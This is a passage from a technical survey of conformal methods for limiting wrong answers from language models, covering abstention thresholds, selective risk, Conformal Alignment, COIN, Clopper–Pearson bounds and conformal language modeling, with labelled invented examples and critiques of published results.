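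The left side equals (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1). In effect, the procedure adds one imaginary question to the calibration set and assumes that the system gets it wrong. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may answer at most 4 of them wrongly, since (4 + 1)/100 is exactly 5%. Here are invented figures for such a set:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1)/100 |
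|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 24 | 25% |
| 6 | 80 | 12 | 13% |
| 8 | 62 | 6 | 7% |
| 9 | 51 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 4% |

The procedure picks nine matches. It guarantees that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question with probability at most 5%, averaged over the new question and the draw of the calibration set.

To see why, suppose someone also knew the right answer to the new question. They could use all 100 questions to find the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 5 of them wrongly. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that it is among the wrong ones is at most 5%. The real procedure doesn't have the right answer to the new question, so it counts that question as answered wrongly, which makes its threshold at least as high. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the chance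 of a wrong answer is still at most 5%.

The last step requires a loss that never rises with the threshold. Otherwise a more cautious threshold could have a higher loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the procedure's average loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. The abstention loss meets the requirement because raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. For other losses, one fix is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest value it takes there or at any higher threshold. This restores the guarantee but makes the procedure very cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a less cautious fix that adjusts the average loss instead, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large calibration sets.

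The imaginary error sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With fewer than 19 questions, 1/(n + 1) is above 5%, so no threshold meets a 5% target and the system always abstains. With larger sets, the procedure is not overly strict, because the average joint error rate is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the score is finely graded and the examples are independent draws. For 99 questions and a 5% target, this lower bound is 3%.

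The same loss works for models that reason before answering. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies conformal risk control to answers from chain-of-thought reasoning and calls the joint error rate the "confident-error rate".

### A guarantee for one calibration set

With a finely graded score, the rule allowing 4 wrong answers in 99 can leave the true joint error rate above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also considered high-probability guarantees, which fail for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

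Markov's inequality gives such a guarantee, but a very weak one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the joint error rate is below α/δ, which is 100% if α and δ are both 5%. Splitting the calibration data gives a tighter bound. For δ = 5%, the developer divides the data into three parts, finds a threshold on each and uses the highest. This fails only if all three thresholds are too low, so with probability at least 95% the joint error rate stays within e (about 2.72) times the target. To guarantee 5%, the developer would have to aim for 1.8% in each part. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it would abstain too often.

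Their main alternative computes an upper confidence bound on the joint error rate at each threshold and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. Because the joint error rate cannot increase as the threshold rises, the method doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds. The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. For 99 questions and δ = 5%, that is 12.3 percentage points, so a 5% target is unattainable even with no errors. The exact binomial calculation from Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives a tighter bound and allows one wrong answer in 99, compared with four under the average guarantee.

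Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested three sharper bounds. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of the observed losses and works for any bounded loss. The Hoeffding–Bentkus and relative-entropy bounds rely on each loss being either 0 or 1.

### Deciding which answers are right

Counting the wrong calibration answers requires a match function, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Two common ones compare words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. F1 combines them:

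F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On 100 hand-checked TriviaQA answers, most of them short, F1 with a threshold of 0.25 and recall with a threshold of 0.5 both classified every answer correctly. On 100 hand-checked answers from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have been somewhere, F1 misclassified 45 and recall 13 at the same thresholds. One puzzle asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where witnesses saw her during the day. The reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", but the model's correct reply ran to 115 words because it went through the witnesses one by one. Most of those words are not in the reference, so precision and F1 are low. Recall can also lead to wrong answers being accepted, since a long reply may mention 1pm and 4pm but reach a different conclusion.

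For these puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed the model the question and had it rate the similarity of the answer and the reference from 0 to 10. They tuned the threshold on the hand-checked answers and chose 7, at which the model misjudged 4 in 100.

The tuning itself uses conformal risk control. For the guarantee, the dangerous mistake is a false match, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer. Raising the judge's threshold can only remove false matches, so that loss has the required shape. (The formula printed in the paper counts rejected answers instead, which would rise with the threshold, but the argument needs false matches.) Rejecting right answers makes the system abstain more but never hides an error. Every wrong answer is either one that the judge rejects or a false match, so

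true error rate ≤ error rate according to the judge + false-match rate.

With 4 errors in 100, the limit on the false-match rate is (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%. A 5% target for the joint error rate on Temporal Sequences therefore guarantees only that the rate is at most about 10% once the judge's mistakes are included. On TriviaQA, where recall made no errors in 100, this correction adds about 1 percentage point.

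The judge is also not independent of the system it judges. On Temporal Sequences, the same model wrote the answers, compared them with each other and checked them against the reference, using the same similarity prompt for both comparisons. If it judges "1pm to 4pm" and "1pm to 5pm" equivalent, the agreement score goes up and the calibration data record a wrong answer as right.

Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous than a lenient judge. *IntroConformal* (2026) randomly flipped the right-or-wrong labels of 5%, 10% and 15% of the calibration claims, which came from LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. Abstention rose from 25% to 54%, 68% and 77%, while the true error rate fell. *SCOPE* (2026), which covers language models that choose the better of two responses, found the same pattern, and many configurations almost stopped answering when 20% of labels were flipped. When most answers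 are right, random flips create more apparent errors than they remove. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, flipping a tenth of the labels marks about 9 right answers as wrong and 1 wrong answer as right, for a total of 18 apparent errors. A lenient judge only marks wrong answers as right, so the threshold comes out too low, and this can't be detected from the calibration data.

### Results with Gemini Pro

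Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran the method with Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 Temporal Sequences questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They compared the two agreement scores with the log-probability of the first answer, that is, the logarithm of its string probability. Adjusting this for length never helped. These are the shares of test questions on which the system abstained under conformal risk control, with the largest calibration sets (3,200 and 800 questions):

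| Questions | Joint error target | Expected match count | Match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 33% | 41% | 61% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 65% | 100% | 54% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 12% | 14% | 37% |

The joint error rate on the test questions was below the target in every case. On Temporal Sequences, which has long answers, using log-probability led to almost twice as many abstentions as using the expected match count. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, log-probability led to fewer abstentions at a 10% target but three times as many at 20%, although Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe the two scores as performing similarly there.

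The match count abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% target because it has only eleven possible values. The strictest rule that still allows some answers is to require ten matches out of ten. The procedure would have chosen that rule if it had met the target, so the model must have given wrong answers that all ten samples supported to about a tenth of the calibration questions or more. The coarse steps also caused extra abstentions on Temporal Sequences, where requiring nine matches meant abstaining on 21% of the test questions and requiring ten meant 41%, with no option in between.

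A system with a perfect confidence score would withhold only wrong answers. When the system answered nearly everything, it was wrong on about 12% of the Temporal Sequences questions and 20% of the TriviaQA questions, so with a perfect score it could meet a 10% error target by withholding about 2% and 10% of answers, respectively. The guarantee held on TriviaQA with the expected match count as the score, but the system withheld 65% of its answers, and roughly four in five of those were right.

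With 3,200 calibration questions, the high-probability methods added few abstentions, except for the empirical Bernstein bound. At the 10% target on Temporal Sequences, with the expected match count, the empirical Bernstein bound abstained on 29% of questions, compared with 10% for Hoeffding–Bentkus and 12% for both the relative-entropy bound and conformal risk control.

The published results for small calibration sets are hard to reconcile with the theory. With ten calibration questions and δ = 5%, even a method that makes no errors can only bound its error rate at 26%, so any valid high-probability method with a 10% target would have to abstain on every question. Yet the relative-entropy method abstained on less than 1% of Temporal Sequences questions and was wrong on 12%. Those figures cannot come from the bound as written, so they are not reliable evidence of how much abstention a high-probability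 guarantee requires when labels are scarce.

### Joint error and selective risk

Suppose that a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 50 wrong. Its joint error rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, so it meets a 5% target. But its selective risk is 50/200, so a quarter of the answers that users receive are wrong. The two rates are linked by

selective risk = joint error rate / answer rate.

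The TriviaQA results show how far apart they can be. Dividing the average joint error rates by the average answer rates gives these approximate figures:

| Score | Joint error target | Answer rate | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected match count | 20% | 89% | 14.2% | 16% |
| Expected match count | 10% | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Log-probability | 20% | 63% | 14.3% | 23% |
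| Log-probability | 10% | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |

For the expected match count, tightening the target halved the joint error rate, but the share of wrong answers among those given rose from 16% to 20%. With only 200 test questions, the rise may be due to chance. The extra abstentions made the remaining answers more reliable with log-probability, but there is no sign that they did so with the expected match count.

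Conformal risk control cannot simply target selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) instead, because selective risk can rise with the threshold. In the invented example with 99 questions, raising the number of required matches from nine to ten withholds twenty right answers and one wrong one, which raises selective risk from 7.8% to 10%. Other methods bound selective risk directly. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses a confidence bound.

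The joint error rate is a sensible target for an operator who wants to limit the number of wrong answers per thousand questions. Someone who has just received an answer needs the selective risk. An operator can convert between the two using the answer rate, which takes no labels to measure. If the joint error rate is at most 5% and the system answers half of all questions, the selective risk is at most 10%.

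A limit on selective risk also requires a minimum amount of abstention, however good the score. Kotte (2026) works this out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the target α is lower, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. In the best case, every withheld answer is wrong, and abstaining on exactly this share then brings selective risk down to α. Kotte measured μ for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They were wrong on an average of 44% of TriviaQA questions and 80% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. With a 10% target, they would have to abstain on at least 38% and 78% respectively. A developer can do this calculation before collecting any scores.

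Real scores need more abstention than this minimum, and often no threshold can be certified. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound in 72, and a newer bound based on betting strategies in 80. In the Gemini experiments, however, empirical Bernstein did clearly worse than the specialised bounds.

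### Choosing the answer rate instead

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between the two error rates their main objection to the earlier method. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, published in April 2026, they argue that anyone can see whether a system has answered, so the useful number is the chance that an answer is right once the system has given it. Their method starts from the answer rate:

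1. Compute an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each of n calibration questions.
2. Choose an answer rate 1 − α, and compute a threshold τ from these scores as in split conformal prediction.
3. Answer a new question if its uncertainty score is at most τ, and abstain otherwise.

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction guarantees an answer rate between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and this part needs no labels. Labels come in when estimating accuracy. Let c be the number of calibration questions that the model answers correctly, and let 1 − β be the share of these with scores of at most τ, after a small correction. Bayes' rule then gives

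P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

With 999 calibration questions and an answer rate of 50%, τ is the 500th smallest score. If the model gets 600 questions right, and 420 of these are among the 500 it would answer, then 1 − β is 420/601 and the bound is 83.8%. The observed accuracy on the 500 answers is 84%.

The bound is suspiciously close to the observed figure, since accuracy measured on 500 answers has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The proof's weak step is treating c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, as its true accuracy. The two are equal only on average over calibration sets, so the formula is better read as an estimate than as a guaranteed minimum. The method also doesn't cap the error rate. A user who wants 95% of answers to be right has to try different answer rates until the estimate looks high enough, and the more rates they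 try, the more likely it is that an estimate looks high enough by chance.

Xu and colleagues also change the uncertainty score, computing it from the model's internal state instead of repeated samples. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. For each token, they measure how much these blocks contribute to the internal representation, how far they rotate it, and how close the result is to the direction typical of right answers. Rotation matters because, unlike stretching, it can change how the model ranks possible next tokens. A small trained program combines these measurements with the token probabilities. The score requires access to the model's internals and many labels, with 80% of each dataset used to build it and only 10% used for calibration.

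Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy on the questions it answered, at 75.0%. Its AUROC for Gemma 3 4B on TruthfulQA was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.44 for semantic entropy. On school maths problems its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the next best method. On CommonsenseQA it led by only 0.72 to 0.71. Some of the advantage may come from training on labels rather than from the geometry. Xu and colleagues applied the same training step to most of the competing scores and seldom improved them, but each of those scores is a single number, which leaves little to learn from. A plain classifier trained on the same internal states would be a closer comparison, and the eight competing methods don't include one.

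These accuracy figures also depend on an automatic judge. The program HHEM accepts an answer if it scores above 0.8 for similarity to the reference. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then review the rejected answers and reinstate those that both classify as correct. This review can only raise the measured accuracy, because it does not recheck the answers that HHEM wrongly accepted.

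## Conformal alignment and COIN: limiting errors among released answers

Conformal abstention limits the joint error rate, but users see only the released answers. They therefore need a limit on the selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong. Conformal Alignment limits this share by selecting trustworthy outputs from a batch, while COIN does so by setting one threshold for all future questions.

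### A share that can rise and fall

Selective risk is a ratio, so it is unstable when the system releases few answers. A single wrong answer makes it 20% if the system releases five answers, but only 0.5% if it releases 200. Selective risk can also rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the proof of conformal risk control does not cover it.

Angelopoulos (2026) rewrites the ratio as a sum in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. For an error target α, each released wrong answer counts as 1 − α, each released right answer as −α, and each abstention as zero. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of these numbers is zero or less. *SCOPE* describes this as a budget. With a 20% target, a wrong answer adds 0.8 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.2, so four right answers offset one wrong one. The total still goes up and down as the system releases more answers.

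*LEC* (2025) uses this sum to pick the most permissive threshold at which the number of wrong calibration answers released, plus one, is at most α times the total number released. The extra error resembles the imaginary one in conformal risk control, but here it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays below the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) disproves the general guarantee with a data distribution for which the rule, given 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, has a selective risk of 20.8%, slightly above the target. The rule can fail because it searches many thresholds for the most permissive one that meets the condition, and some meet it by chance.

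Angelopoulos showed that the excess depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves along the ranked examples when any one example is removed. The selective risk is then at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

With a 20% target, 999 calibration examples and an E[K] of 5, the excess is at most 0.8 percentage points. A score that ranks answers well tends to keep K small. But E[K] is unknown, and Angelopoulos estimates it by resampling the data, so the resulting bound is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

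### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, treat the choice of outputs as a series of statistical tests. "Alignment" here means that an output meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with an expert's answer. The developer has labelled examples and a batch of m new outputs without labels. The method has four steps:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
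2. Use the training set to fit a predictor that scores how likely an output is to meet the standard. Its inputs can include semantic entropy, P(True) and similar measures.
3. Give each new output a conformal p-value: p = (1 + the number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).
4. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th is at most αk/m, and release the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

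A small p-value is evidence that an output is good, because few bad calibration outputs scored as high. If the new output is exchangeable with the n calibration outputs, the chance that it is bad and has a p-value of t or less is at most t. This is because a bad new output has a p-value of t or less only if it is among the t(n + 1) highest-scoring bad outputs, counting itself. Since the new output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 outputs, the chance that it is one of those high-scoring bad outputs is at most t.

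Step 4 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians introduced in 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. It limits the false discovery rate (FDR), which in this setting is

FDR = E[bad outputs released / all outputs released],

where the share counts as zero if the system releases nothing. Here is an invented example with 99 calibration outputs, ten new outputs and a 20% target, which makes the limit for the k-th p-value 0.02k:

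| Rank | Bad calibration outputs scoring as high | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | no |
| 4 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | yes |
| 5 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | yes |
| 6 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | no |
| 7 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.14 | no |
| 8 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | no |
| 9 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.18 | no |
| 10 | 37 | 0.38 | 0.20 | no |

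The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the system releases the top five outputs. That includes the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. At a cutoff of 0.10, each of the ten outputs has at most a 10% chance of being both bad and released, so the system releases at most one bad output on average, which is 20% of the five released. This argument is only rough, because the cutoff depends on the data. Gui and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α if the scores have no ties and each new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the rest of the batch.

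### Trivia questions and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and CoQA with OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat. Each batch had 500 questions. They counted an answer as good if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was at least 0.3. The predictor was a logistic regression on P(True) and several measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers.

Averaged over 500 runs, the FDR on TriviaQA stayed at or below the target at every level from 5% to 95%. At a 5% target, the method released about half of Llama 2's good answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with no more than a quarter of Llama 2's.

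For comparison, Gui and colleagues treated P(True) as a probability and released every answer that scored at least 1 − α. The share of errors among released answers exceeded the target because the models were overconfident, and this rule also released fewer of the good answers. When the predictor used only one feature, P(True) was among the least useful for OPT, and measures of word overlap between the sampled answers were the most useful. That ranking may partly reflect the fact that correctness was also judged by word overlap.

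The number of labelled examples needed depends on the target and the size of the batch, though Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred are enough. In their runs with 100 labelled examples, only 30 were left for calibration, so no p-value could be below 1/31, or 3.2%. With a 5% target and 500 outputs, the procedure could release something only if at least 323 of them outscored every bad calibration output. With 2,000 labelled examples, 600 of them for calibration, 17 such outputs would be enough.

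In the radiology experiment, a small vision-language model wrote reports for chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. A program called CheXbert converted each generated report, and the radiologist's report on the same image, into 14 yes-or-no labels. A generated report counted as good if at least 12 labels matched. The FDR again stayed within the target, though the method released a smaller share of the good reports than of the good trivia answers.

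A report can miss two findings and still count as good under that standard, so a 1% FDR would not mean that 99% of the released reports were safe to act on. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human judgement and suggest using human labels instead.

### COIN and the Clopper–Pearson bound

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets a single threshold that the system can apply to each question as it arrives. The method works with any uncertainty score. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration answers that the system would release and how many of them are wrong. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among released answers. Finally, it chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the target error rate.

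The main version uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the exact binomial calculation in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. For w wrong answers among m released, statistical software gives it directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. Here are invented counts for a 10% target and δ = 5%:

| Answers released | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
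| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 10.6% |

COIN would choose the third threshold. The observed error rate at the fourth is 8%, but a true rate above 10% could plausibly have produced it. Hoeffding's bound, which COIN offers as a faster alternative, is looser, giving 13.7% instead of 8.3% for 10 errors in 200 answers.

Each Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but COIN picks its threshold after seeing the counts. One valid approach is to test thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to permissive, and stop at the first failure. The search can then end at an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. COIN's formula similarly requires every stricter threshold to pass. Taken literally, however, this formula would make the search fail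 immediately, because a threshold that releases a single right answer has an error bound of 95%, and meeting a 10% target requires at least 29 released answers even if none is wrong. The search must therefore start at a preset threshold that releases enough answers.

COIN's implementation, as described, takes the largest threshold that passes. That choice needs a correction for the search over thresholds, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out for a similar method with two thresholds. That paper omits the correction from its own main experiments, on the grounds that errors stayed under control without it.

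Dong and Shinnou include the correction in their theorem. They fix a grid of K thresholds before seeing the calibration results and compute each bound with δ/K in place of δ. All K bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can choose any threshold that passes. With the four thresholds above, the corrected bound is 10.6% for the third and 9.6% for the second, so the system releases 200 calibration answers instead of 300. But their published algorithm scans every calibration score with the uncorrected δ. They justify this as testing in a fixed order, but the algorithm continues after a threshold fails, so their theorem does not cover it.

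### What the COIN experiments show

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used half the data for calibration, set δ to 5%, and repeated the random split 100 times. The average test error stayed below the target. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA with a 15% target, the average error was 12.6%. It fell to 10.2% when they used a tenth of the data for calibration, because fewer examples make the bound more conservative.

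Another measure is power, the share of correct answers that the system releases. On CommonsenseQA, with the same model and target, COIN's power was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for Conformal Alignment. COIN's power reached 1 at a 19% target, but the model was wrong on only about 16% of the questions, so the system could release every answer and still meet that target.

The comparison is unfair to Conformal Alignment because Wang, Duan and colleagues recorded a power of zero for every trial in which the test error exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment guarantees only that the average error is within the target. A method whose average error is close to the target can exceed it in about half of its trials, which would cut its recorded power roughly in half.

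The same scoring explains why, with Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version had a power of 0.92 and the Clopper–Pearson version only 0.79. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's, so it cannot release more answers from the same data. The difference must come from trials recorded as zero. If both versions used the same splits, at least 13 in 100 Clopper–Pearson trials must have been recorded this way. Some of these may be due to chance variation in the test questions, and others to the uncorrected search.

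The choice of match function can matter more than the choice of bound. COIN counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was above 0.7, while Dong and Shinnou used 0.6. For Qwen2.5-14B, the error rate was at least 19% in the first study and 9% in the second. On CommonsenseQA, where the match function only compares options, the two studies' error rates differ by at most half a percentage point. Other differences in set-up may contribute to the gap on TriviaQA, but a user comparing two "10% error" guarantees needs to know how each study defined an error.

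### Judging correctness by entailment

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced exact matching with entailment, so a generated answer counts as right if the reference answer follows from it. For example, when asked who plays Draco Malfoy, Alpaca-7B named Tom Felton, while the reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton". Exact matching counts this as an error, which leads to unnecessary abstentions.

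People have to label whether each answer entails its reference, which is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that also uses unlabelled pairs. A language model trained to detect contradictions labels these pairs as right or wrong. The true error rate among released answers can then be written as

share labelled wrong + share wrong but labelled right − share right but labelled wrong.

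The method bounds the first term from the unlabelled pairs and the other two from human-labelled pairs. If the first is at most 12%, the second at most 5% and the third at least 2%, the true error rate is at most 15%. This lets the developer use automatic labels without assuming they are right.

The experiments used Natural Questions, a 25% error target and δ = 2%. The system answered 73% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and was wrong on 16% of those answers. With Alpaca-7B it answered 32% and was wrong on 7% of those. Lee and colleagues take this error rate, far below the target, as a sign that their bound is too loose. With exact matching, the method could not certify the 25% target for either model.

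String probability was not enough as the only score to certify the target for either model, but agreement among sampled answers was. The full method chooses between these scores or combines them. It answered slightly fewer questions than the version using agreement alone, which answered 78% of them for GPT-3.5.

The labels are looser than the definition of entailment. For example, one answer marked correct says a film came out in 2008, which does not entail the reference answer of 25 December 2008. That judgement may be sensible for most users, but it means the guarantee covers answers that people accepted as close enough. A later paper, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025), applies the same approach to computer code, using automatically generated unit tests in place of the reference answer.

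### An average over batches or a bound for one threshold

Conformal Alignment's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and batches. COIN aims for a high-probability bound, which, if valid, fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Neither guarantee limits the errors in a particular batch of released answers.

The FDR also counts an empty batch as free of errors. A procedure that released nothing in nine batches out of ten, and only wrong answers in the tenth, would have an FDR of 10%. In a batch of one, the share of bad outputs is either 0 or 1, so the FDR is the probability of releasing a wrong answer, which is the joint error rate. Conformal Alignment therefore suits work that arrives in large batches, such as a day's X-ray reports. For a chatbot that must answer each question immediately, a fixed threshold with a high-probability bound is better. Both approaches assume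 that new questions come from the same source as the calibration data.

A guarantee on the average error rate does not always let the system answer more questions than a high-probability guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues repaired *LEC*'s rule by starting from a threshold found safe on separate data and loosening it by a limited number of steps. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% error target, the repaired method released 78% of answers, and 8% of those were wrong. Releasing every answer would have met the target, because the model was wrong on only about 16% of questions. High-probability tests released more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

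### When no threshold passes

Sometimes the data cannot support the target at any threshold. With a 5% target and δ = 5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound needs at least 59 released calibration answers with no errors, and the Hoeffding bound needs 600. Correcting for the search over thresholds raises these numbers. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the Clopper–Pearson version found no threshold for a 5% target in 34 of 100 random splits, and the Hoeffding version found none in any split.

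In this case, Conformal Alignment releases nothing from the batch, Dong and Shinnou's program reports that the target is unattainable, and the repaired version of *LEC* abstains on every question. Lee and colleagues' method returns the system with the lowest error bound it could find, along with that bound. This is useful if the operator checks the bound, since someone who asked for 10% might receive a system certified only at 14%.

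Dong and Shinnou's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure finds either a safe threshold or none. This probability is over all calibration sets, including those that produce no threshold, so when few sets produce one, a large share of the thresholds found could be unsafe. With δ = 0.05, if only 10 calibration sets in 100 produce a threshold, 5 of those 10 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 5% target error rate, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold in 14 of 100 splits, and the test error in those 14 averaged 5.5%.

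If no threshold can be certified at the target error rate, a developer can collect more labels, find a score that ranks answers better, or accept a higher error rate. If the bounds include the correction for a preset grid of thresholds, they hold for all those thresholds at once, so the developer can loosen the target and reuse the same calibration data without weakening the guarantee.

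## Conformal language modeling: sampling until one answer is probably right

A system that cannot give a single answer at the error rate a user wants can still offer a shortlist. Split conformal prediction cannot build this shortlist directly, because there are too many possible texts to score. Quach and colleagues instead calibrated how a program samples from the model. Their method, conformal language modeling, draws answers one at a time, keeps the promising ones, and stops when the set is likely enough to contain an admissible answer, meaning one that passes a chosen test of correctness. It uses questions with known answers to set the stopping rule.

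### If the success rate were known

Suppose each sample is right with the same known probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k samples are all wrong is then (1 − p)ᵏ. To keep this at or below an error target ε, the program needs

k = ln ε / ln(1 − p) samples, rounded up to a whole number.

With p = 0.3 and ε = 5%, the formula gives 8.4, so the program draws nine samples. The probability that all nine are wrong is 0.7⁹, or 4%. With eight samples, it would be 5.8%.

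Quach and colleagues offer this only as a toy case, because nobody knows p for a new question. The model's average success rate is no substitute for p. If p is 0.59 for half of the questions and 0.01 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but nine samples include a right answer for only 54% of questions.

### Drawing, rejecting and stopping

The real procedure uses three thresholds:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
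2. Reject it if its quality score is too low.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Stop if the set's confidence score is high enough or the sampling budget has run out. If not, return to step 1.

In the experiments, the quality score was the string probability, partly corrected for length. An answer of n tokens scores

exp( ln p(y | x) / L ), where L = ((5 + n)/6)^0.6.

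If every token has a probability of 0.95, a twenty-token answer scores 0.65 and a sixty-token answer scores 0.48. Without the correction, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.05, so the correction removes much but not all of the penalty for length. Quach and colleagues measured similarity by word overlap (ROUGE-L). They tried three measures of confidence in the whole set, which were the number of samples drawn, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

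Here is an invented run on the *Middlemarch* question. It uses plain string probability as the quality score and the sum as the set's confidence. The program rejects answers with quality below 0.12 or similarity above 0.6, and stops when the sum reaches 0.65:

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Jane Austen" | 0.30 | keep | 0.30 |
| 2 | "George Eliot" | 0.25 | keep | 0.55 |
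| 3 | "It was George Eliot" | 0.20 | reject: similarity of 0.67 to draw 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | "Charlotte Brontë" | 0.10 | reject: low quality | 0.55 |
| 5 | "Mary Ann Evans" | 0.15 | keep and stop | 0.70 |

The final set names the right author twice, because word overlap cannot connect a pen name with a real one.

The thresholds also interact. If the minimum quality were 0.08, the program would keep "Charlotte Brontë", reach a sum of 0.65 and stop before the fifth draw. Loosening a filter therefore does not always raise coverage, because it can end the search before the program draws a right answer.

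### Learn Then Test

The method is designed to give a high-probability guarantee, with an error target ε and a tolerated chance δ of drawing a bad calibration set. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets yield thresholds with at least 90% coverage.

Split conformal prediction cannot deliver this guarantee here, because it tunes a single threshold and relies on coverage rising steadily with it. Quach and colleagues used a more general tool, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for tasks such as object detection, where a user may want to limit several kinds of error at once. It has four steps:

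1. List a finite number of settings, each a combination of values for the three thresholds.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its true miss rate is above ε.
3. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration questions.
4. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.

A failure is a calibration question for which the set contains no admissible answer. If a setting fails on w of n questions, its p-value is the chance of w or fewer failures when the true miss rate is exactly ε:

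p = Σ C(n, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with the sum running from j = 0 to j = w.

This is the lower tail of a binomial distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound uses the same calculation, but here we fix the error rate at the target and solve for the probability.

For example, a setting might fail on 12 of 200 questions when the target miss rate is 10%. A true miss rate of 10% would produce 20 failures on average, and the formula gives a probability of 0.032 for 12 or fewer. This p-value is below 0.05, so the setting passes at δ = 5% if it is the only one tested. With 13 failures, the p-value would be 0.057 and the setting would not pass.

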